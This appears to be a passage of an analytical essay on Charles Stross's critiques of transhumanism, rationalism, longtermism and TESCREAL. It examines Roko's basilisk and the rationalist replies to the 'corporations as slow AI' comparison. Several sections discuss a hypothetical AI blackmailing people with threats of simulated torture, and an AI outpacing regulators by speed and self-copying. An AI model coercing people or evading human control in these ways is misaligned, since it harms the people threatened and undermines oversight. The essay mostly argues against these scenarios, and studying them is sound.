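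Roko, however, had already conceded that the punishment would be unjust. He thought a utilitarian AI might inflict it anyway because of its effect on behaviour. The same confusion came up on the Penny Arcade forum, in the thread *Roko's Basilisk, or why we're all going to robot hell*. One user recalled Stross as concluding, more or less, that we shouldn't expect human emotions such as vengefulness from something we can't understand. Another answered that the AI wasn't angry and was trying to make the world better.

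Distance does matter to an AI that cares only about results, because a threat is worth making only if compliance achieves something. At 150,000 deaths a day, bringing the AI forward by a minute would save about 100 lives, and by a thousandth of a second about 0.002. If most donors have an effect closer to the second figure, threatening them is hardly worthwhile.

A defender of the basilisk could reply that early causes can have large effects. In Yudkowsky's view, the people who choose the seed AI's goals matter more than anyone who comes later, because every successor is supposed to inherit those goals. Stross's argument therefore gives ordinary donors more reassurance than it gives the programmers.

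### Pascal's wager in numbers

Suppose that you would lose 10,000 units of whatever you value by giving the AI what it wants. You think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI will exist and punish you if you refuse, and you would lose 10^15 units if it did. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of a million units from refusing, a hundred times what you would lose by complying. So it seems you should comply.

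People did reason like this in the original thread. When someone suggested that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI, the reply was that 10^50 lives were at stake, so the probability hardly mattered.

The usual objection to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, and some of them might punish people who believe out of self-interest. There are many possible AIs too. Suppose a second AI, equally likely and equally cruel, would punish everyone who paid. If you pay, you lose 10,000 units for certain and face an expected loss of a million from the second AI. If you refuse, you face only the expected loss of a million from the first, so refusing is better. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI, and Roko accepted the many-gods objection in 2020.

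This objection is weaker than it looks. With these numbers, paying becomes worthwhile again if the probability of the first AI exceeds that of the second by more than one in 100 billion, which is only 1% of the probability we started with. Someone who is already worried can easily find a reason to think the first AI is 1% likelier. But nobody can estimate such probabilities nearly that precisely, so the calculation is useless as a guide, and a person would do better to think about what else 10,000 units could buy.

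The basilisk also differs from Pascal's wager because people have to build the AI, while God's existence doesn't depend on what we do. Yudkowsky said that if he had ever expected a particular design to torture people, he would have built a different one.

### Why ignoring the threat works

The stronger answer to Roko is that the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat.

Suppose the AI values a donation at 50 units and counts the computing power and suffering involved in punishing one person as a loss of 10. It considers a policy of punishing any of 100 people who don't give. If the policy would persuade 40 of them, the AI gains 2,000 units and loses 600 by punishing the rest, so the policy is worthwhile. If all 100 would ignore the threat, it gains nothing and loses 1,000. An AI that could predict people well enough to blackmail them would foresee this and not threaten them. If 40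 would give in, it would do better to threaten only those 40, because it would then get the same donations without punishing anyone.

Yudkowsky made the same point in his first angry reply, saying people should accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. Conversely, Roko had written that people who gave more because they feared punishment would make the AI even more likely to want to punish them.

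But if the AI can't tell who would refuse, it might punish everyone who didn't pay, including people who would never have given in. RationalWiki answers that a simulation too crude to show whether you would refuse is too crude to be you. That answer is a little hasty, because a crude copy might still suffer.

A better answer is that people today can't inspect the AI's code. They would fear a bluffing AI just as much, so the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that the blackmail would require more technical knowledge of the AI than anyone on Earth had. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* records a similar main objection from its users, that such an agent would have no real reason to follow through.

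Decision theorists disagree about blackmail in general. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, discusses a later theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that recommends refusing a blackmailer and letting the secret come out. They judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how well it works out for the agent, and people known to refuse attract fewer blackmailers. The more orthodox view is that once someone is blackmailing you, you should pay if exposure would be worse for you than paying.

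The basilisk fails on either view. On the orthodox view, the AI has no reason to punish anybody, because punishment can't change whether people donated years before. On Yudkowsky's view, the donors should refuse, so the threat achieves nothing. Roko's argument works only if the AI follows timeless reasoning fully and the donors follow it far enough to fear the threat but not far enough to refuse.

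### Who believed it

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, set out the rationalists' reply when the ban ended in October 2015. He pointed out that almost anyone could post on LessWrong and that the other users had promptly rejected Roko's argument. He also said critics had reversed the argument's purpose by describing it as a way to raise money. When a commenter objected in 2010 that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates instead of donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Bensinger said critics never cited an example of anyone using the basilisk to solicit donations.

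This is a good defence against the charge of extortion, which is much more serious than the charge of posting a bad argument online. RationalWiki reports that some people connected with the institute were already worried about the idea before Roko posted it, and that one of them had nightmares about it. This is evidence that they were afraid of the idea, but not that anyone used it to raise money.

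Yudkowsky later explained the ban on Reddit, writing that he had been shocked that someone would publish an idea that, by its author's own lights, would cause readers to be tortured. He said he had never thought Roko was right, put the probability of a Friendly AI behaving this way at roughly zero, and called removing the post "a huge mistake". He also worried that some variant of the argument might work. His account is believable, and a person can reasonably object to publishing a supposed hazard without thinking it is real. But in his 2010 notice, he called the ideas only "hopefully" false, which is weaker than his later statements. An outsider like Stross, reading about the shouting and the deletions in 2013, could easily have concluded that Yudkowsky believed Roko's argument.

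In a LessWrong thread headed *Out of curiosity, what is the fraction of LW posters that believes this is a genuine risk?*, one user guessed that perhaps fewer than ten people believed in the basilisk, and that more avoided the subject in case it was dangerous, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. A commenter in the 2013 open thread had heard from several distressed readers and attributed almost all of their trauma to Yudkowsky's behaviour.

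The 2016 LessWrong survey asked whether people had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of 1,606 respondents, 142 (8.8%) said yes, another 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for the whole community, and someone can feel anxious about an argument while thinking it is wrong. Still, 142 people is far more than ten. It seems that few rationalists believed the argument, but a noticeable minority found it upsetting.

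A related fear seems to have gone much further for at least one person. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a breakaway group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she persisted in trying to save the world. This is close to the opposite of Roko's scenario, in which the AI punishes people for doing too little. It is the second AI from the Pascal calculation, and LaSota found it as frightening as others had found the first. One case can't show how common such fears are, but it suggests that proving an argument invalid won't always make it harmless.

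Singler made the religious comparison more carefully than Stross had. Her 2018 study, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats the basilisk as a case of implicit religion, meaning a commitment that takes a religious form even if the people who hold it don't call it religious. She examines how the thought experiment drew on older religious arguments, how people on the forum reacted, and why they imagined the singularity as a being with its own intentions.

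Some of the parallels are close. Many Christian and Muslim theologians have held that God may spare people who never heard the true religion but will punish those who heard it and turned away, and Roko's AI makes the same distinction. But most of LessWrong rejected Roko's argument, so it is poor evidence of what the community believed. Stross would have had a better case if he had focused on the ban. The founder of a community devoted to reasoning had declared a thought too dangerous to discuss, and some members stayed away from it on his authority.

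## From transhumanism as heresy to effective altruism, 2017 to 2026

In December 2017 Stross gave a keynote at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. He posted the text in January 2018 as "Dude, you broke the future!" In it he explained why near-future fiction had become so hard to write. For a novel set ten years ahead, he used to assume that 90% of the world already existed, another 9% would follow from visible trends such as Intel's plans for its chips, and 1% would be a complete surprise. He now put the surprises at 5%. He guessed that some of the audience would expect him, as the author of *Accelerando*, to blame an approaching singularity. He briefly said why he didn't, and spent most of the speech on corporations.

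### A Christian heresy

Stross called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy". He said that most transhumanists are fierce atheists but can't escape the Christian history of the civilisation they grew up in. If you read the singularity as a story and mark every place where a miracle has to happen, he argued, you will see that they have reinvented Christianity. He again traced their ideas to Fyodorov, this time through Fyodorov's disciple Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation. He said they had arrived at some of the nastiest ideas in Presbyterianism, the Calvinist Protestantism of Scotland, where he lives, with Roko's basilisk. He told listeners who had never heard of the basilisk that they were now doomed to an eternity in AI hell.

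The complaint about miracles is the best part of Stross's argument because it concerns what transhumanists claim, not where they got it. If nobody can explain a step in a forecast, that is a reason to doubt the forecast. But Stross didn't say which steps he meant. The complaint is fair to someone who confidently expects to upload their mind, since nobody knew how to copy a human brain. It is less fair to believers in self-improving AI, because in 1965 I. J. Good had proposed a mechanism that didn't need a miracle to start, though he may have been wrong about how far the process would go.

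Stross also saw little evidence that human-like AI was coming. He expected "self-optimizing tools" that people could not understand, and that were no more like human intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. Michael Anissimov had used much the same comparison in 2011 to argue the opposite. It supports his argument better, because a 737 flies more than ten times as fast as a seagull and carries over a hundred people, despite being nothing like one.

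### Corporations as slow AI

Stross called companies "very old, very slow AIs". In his account, artificial intelligence arrived in this form some time between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. A company is artificial, the law treats it as a person, and it pursues goals. It replaces its employees much as a body replaces its cells, and can even remove a chief executive who damages the business.

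He then applied one of the rationalists' own thought experiments to them. A *paperclip maximiser* is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can improve itself but can't change its goal, so it eventually turns everything within reach into paperclips, whatever happens to the people who built it. Elon Musk was afraid of such machines, but Stross thought Musk's own companies were maximisers too, with Tesla maximising batteries and SpaceX maximising the cargo it puts into orbit.

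Companies also share the goal of making money, because any company that stops doing so goes bankrupt or is taken over by a bigger one. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate goals. A brewer and an insurer both need revenue, and each may find that the easiest way to get it is to change the law by lobbying or, if it can get away with it, by bribery.

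Stross's main example was the car. Carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers have reshaped cities and foreign policy, and road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year. He admitted that regulation had made cars much safer, but it often fails because industries supply the experts who regulate them and the law is slow. The European Union's rule on website cookies took effect in 2011, by which time websites had plenty of other ways to track people.

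He thought the worst mistake was to pay for the web with advertising, which gave companies a reason to hold people's attention by any means that worked. He warned of personalised propaganda, fake video and apps tuned by software to be addictive. His last example was an app that would find members of a hated group nearby and reward its users for attacking them. He expected that by 2027 nobody could trust a video without a cryptographic signature from the camera. This was a good forecast, made when convincing fakes still took specialist skill and expensive hardware.

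The post drew 767 comments, the first ten of which don't discuss the theology. One reader wondered whether Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy Stross had used as an example, was as effective as it claimed. Another thought he "went off the deep end" with the violent app, since no company would want its users attacking people. A third suggested that arms manufacturers and prison owners might. Someone else asked whether Stross had copied the writer Ted Chiang or Chiang had copied him. Stross replied that he had come across Chiang's essay halfway through writing the speech, and that he had been writing about the idea since 2010.

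### The rationalists' answer

Chiang had argued on BuzzFeed that the real danger was runaway capitalism. Technology billionaires imagine an AI that will stop at nothing, he wrote, because that is how they run their companies. The best-known rationalist reply was *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018). Alexander agreed that companies and AIs might both pursue a goal while ignoring everything else that people value, but he couldn't see how this made AI any less dangerous. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in important ways, he argued, but that doesn't make stars the real fusion plants or mean that engineers will never build one.

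Alexander also disliked Chiang's amateur psychology. As a psychiatrist, he was reluctant to say that patients were projecting their own faults onto others unless he knew them very well, yet Chiang had said it about Silicon Valley as a whole. Some Hollywood celebrities who warn about global warming have behaved appallingly, Alexander argued, but their behaviour isn't evidence about carbon dioxide. He added that the worry about AI hadn't started in Silicon Valley. He credited it to Bostrom, who was at Oxford, and to Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time.

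Alexander's readers disagreed about whether any of this applied to Stross. One accused Stross of "the same half-baked simile". Another answered that Stross hadn't called fears of AI absurd or accused anyone of projection, and had only used companies as a model of how AI was likely to behave. The second reader was mostly right, although Stross did call Musk's alarm "mirror-blind", which comes close to Chiang's diagnosis.

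The speech offers considerable support for the rationalists' position. Stross said that the law copes badly with companies and even worse with "true AIs that evolve too fast" for it, so by his account software could be more dangerous than companies. In 2011, LessWrong commenters had used instrumental convergence against him, arguing that a selfless machine would still have reasons to improve itself. If a battery company will chase money regardless of its founders' intentions, a capable program might do the same despite what its programmers wanted. Stross never explained why this reasoning would apply to companies but not to software.

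Another of Alexander's readers found the comparison insightful at first, but after a few minutes' thought he saw how much "motivated reasoning" it takes to single out corporations. Governments, armies and churches also pursue goals with replaceable staff. Stross said that governments had come to imitate companies, but many governments were ruthless before companies existed.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the fullest account of where the analogy fails. Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material on Arbital, a reference site. A company can far outdo any individual at work that many people can share. Boeing's best airliner is much better than anything one of its engineers could design alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than send its strongest player. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a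 team drawn from the whole world. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, likewise calls corporations superintelligent "only in a limited sense", in that they are strong examples of what a group can do together.

One difference is speed. A company can have a thousand people work at once, but it can't make any of them think a thousand times faster. A program running at 100 times human speed would do a year's thinking in less than four days, while its rivals and regulators would have to respond at their usual pace.

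An AI with enough computers could also run thousands of copies of itself that already had the same knowledge and goals, whereas a company that wants more engineers has to find them, train them and get them to understand one another. The AI might also rewrite its own algorithms, but a company can't redesign its employees' brains.

Those employees also restrain it. Arbital points out that even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. An executive who has a rival murdered risks prison, while most of the profit goes to other people. Stross's own figures also suggest that companies aren't very good at surviving. He said that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017.

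But the human restraint weakens as companies replace staff with software, as Stross had noticed them doing. One of Alexander's readers combined the two worries, arguing that the organisations most likely to build a very powerful AI are companies that put money above almost everything else, so the AI may end up with the same priority. This is a better argument than Chiang's, and it gives people who fear companies and people who fear AI a reason to want some of the same rules.

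### The Torment Nexus

In November 2023 Stross gave a talk in Stuttgart titled *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*, which began with "a heartfelt apology" for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs. Werdmuller (2023) quoted the apology under the same title. The Torment Nexus comes from a 2021 joke by the writer Alex Blechman, in which a novelist invents it as a warning and a technology company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*.

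Stross made the same case to a wider public in *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying…*, a December 2023 essay in Scientific American. Musk wants to colonise Mars, and Jeff Bezos wants giant habitats in orbit. The investor Peter Thiel has put money into life extension and floating settlements at sea. Mark Zuckerberg spent $10 billion on the Metaverse, a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. But science fiction writers are entertainers, Stross wrote, and any foresight they show is accidental. They recycle earlier writers' work, like a language model trained on the output of older models, and so they pass on old prejudices. He singled out John W. Campbell, an influential magazine editor who was also a racist.

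The economics blogger Noah Smith replied in *In defense of science fiction* that it was hard to find a Torment Nexus on Stross's list, because novelists usually present space settlement and longer lives as good things. Smith also noticed that Stross was making two different complaints: that billionaires misunderstand books meant as warnings, and that they understand Campbell's kind of science fiction and absorb its politics. Smith doubted the second because there is science fiction for every political taste, and right-wing billionaires may simply like the books that agree with them.

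Stross could answer that billionaires misread some books and absorb others, but he would have to show who took what from which book. The Metaverse is his best example of a misreading, since *Snow Crash* is set in a miserable future. But most of that misery comes from the collapse of government, and the hero enjoys the Metaverse. Another of his examples supports Smith, because Musk evidently liked the spaceships in Iain M. Banks's novels without becoming a socialist. Musk names the barges on which his rockets land after those spaceships, and Stross describes the novels as being about a galactic socialist utopia.

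Musk has since confirmed that science fiction inspires him, telling Pentagon leaders in January 2026, "We want to make Star Trek real, OK?", according to Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026). The remark supports Stross's claim about influence, but *Star Trek* isn't a warning either.

In a passage of the talk quoted in *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), Stross discussed the AI safety summit the British government had just held at Bletchley Park. He said AI marketers' hype had collided there with "the Rationalist obsession", and that the panic came from stories by people like him. He thought it was "bullshit", and that very rich people were using half-remembered fiction to get more money out of investors.

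That describes Yudkowsky poorly, though it may fit some people who sell AI. Earlier that year he had called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest models, which would have deterred any investor who believed him.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Stross seems not to have written a post about effective altruism in the 2010s, and the Leipzig speech doesn't mention it. By October 2021 he had apparently criticised *longtermism*, the view that effects on the distant future should count heavily in what we do now. In the MetaFilter thread *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021), a reader wrote that it was hubris, and close to cult religion, to think humanity has a destiny and that you have worked out what it is, and added that Stross had said the same thing "much more succinctly". His criticism of effective altruism by name dates from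 the end of 2023.

Stross gave effective altruism one sentence in the Scientific American essay, writing that it and longtermism "both discount relieving present-day suffering" to pay for a better world centuries from now. He was harsher in the talk. According to *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like…*, a blog post recommending the talk, he said longtermists put trillions of people who don't exist yet ahead of today's global poor. He also said longtermism assumes a destiny for humanity and is therefore "a secular religion".

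This is wrong about effective altruism. Many effective altruists still give mainly to the global poor, and buying malaria nets relieves present-day suffering about as directly as money can.

It is much closer to the truth about longtermism. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote that we can often begin evaluating actions by ignoring their effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, and that short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers". Torres quoted this against them in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*.

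Arithmetic shows how they reached that conclusion. Suppose that $1 million spent on malaria nets saves 200 lives, and that the same money spent on preventing extinction cuts the risk by one in a trillion. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, cutting the risk saves 0.008 lives on average, far fewer than the nets. But if 10 million billion people might live in the future, it saves 10,000, far more than the nets. The conclusion depends on the size of the future population and the tiny reduction in risk. Nobody can measure either, and Stross could have attacked longtermism on that point without mentioning religion.

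The charge about destiny is weaker. Longtermists who work on extinction do so because they think humanity may have no future. Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. A person can also fear AI without being a longtermist, since anyone who expects it to kill everyone within twenty years has reason to want to stop it, even if they don't care about the distant future.

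Stross also missed an obvious example in Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist who had said he was getting rich in order to give the money away. A jury convicted him of fraud about a week before the Stuttgart talk appeared online. The Scientific American essay is about rich men who use grand visions of the future to justify getting richer, but it doesn't mention him.

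### TESCREAL

Stross called the billionaires' creed TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, coined it with the philosopher Émile Torres. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explained that they had been writing a paper about the race to build human-level AI and needed a shorter way to refer to all seven.

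TESCREAL has some use as shorthand, because the groups share a history, much of it on the extropians' mailing list. Stross went further and treated them as a single program. He described the seven as "separate but overlapping beliefs", but by the end of the same paragraph he was calling TESCREAL "essentially a theological program" that exists to enrich its high priests.

The main reply from effective altruists is Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024). It defines the seven terms one by one, and the definitions alone greatly weaken the case for grouping them. Cosmism is nearly a synonym for extropianism, and rationalism and effective altruism are communities whose members can reject everything else on the list. For example, a vegetarian who gives a tenth of her salary to GiveWell's charities and thinks the singularity is nonsense is an effective altruist, but Stross's theological programme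 has nothing to do with her.

The acronym also obscures the biggest disagreement among the people it covers, over whether to build powerful AI quickly or stop. Stross gave the investor Marc Andreessen as one of his examples of a dangerous billionaire, citing his "techno-optimist manifesto", which lists existential risk among the ideas Andreessen regards as enemies. Andreessen and Yudkowsky may have read the same novels, but a government could not follow both men's advice on AI.

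Some critics go further and call TESCREAL a conspiracy theory. That label is too strong for Stross's version, which depends only on rich men having read similar books when they were young.

### Since 2023

Stross has kept to the religious explanation. In his 2025 interview with AFP, he described believers in TESCREAL as former Christians reinventing religion. His posts of December 2025 and August 2026 were mainly about executives and language models.

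Other writers have made similar arguments. Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever* argues that tech billionaires' visions distract people from global warming, inequality and the danger of nuclear war, according to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*. In an essay that oook.info excerpted in August 2026, Otto Scharmer called the race to human-level AI the Last Day "rebuilt in a datacenter". He had just spent a week in China, where nobody he met talked about AI in terms of utopia or doom. One visitor's week of meetings isn't enough to show that this is generally true. If it were, it would be some evidence that Christianity has shaped how Westerners imagine AI, but it wouldn't show whether they are wrong.

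Religious conservatives now make the religious comparison too. Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, argued in the Catholic magazine Crisis that TESCREAL amounts to a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". Stross, an atheist, had compared the same ideas to Presbyterianism. Catholics and Presbyterians have disagreed for more than four centuries, so if transhumanism resembles both, the resemblance probably lies in things that nearly all Christians believe, such as eternal life and a coming end of the world. These similarities are real but very general, and Alexander warned in 2018 that people who look for such resemblances will always find them.
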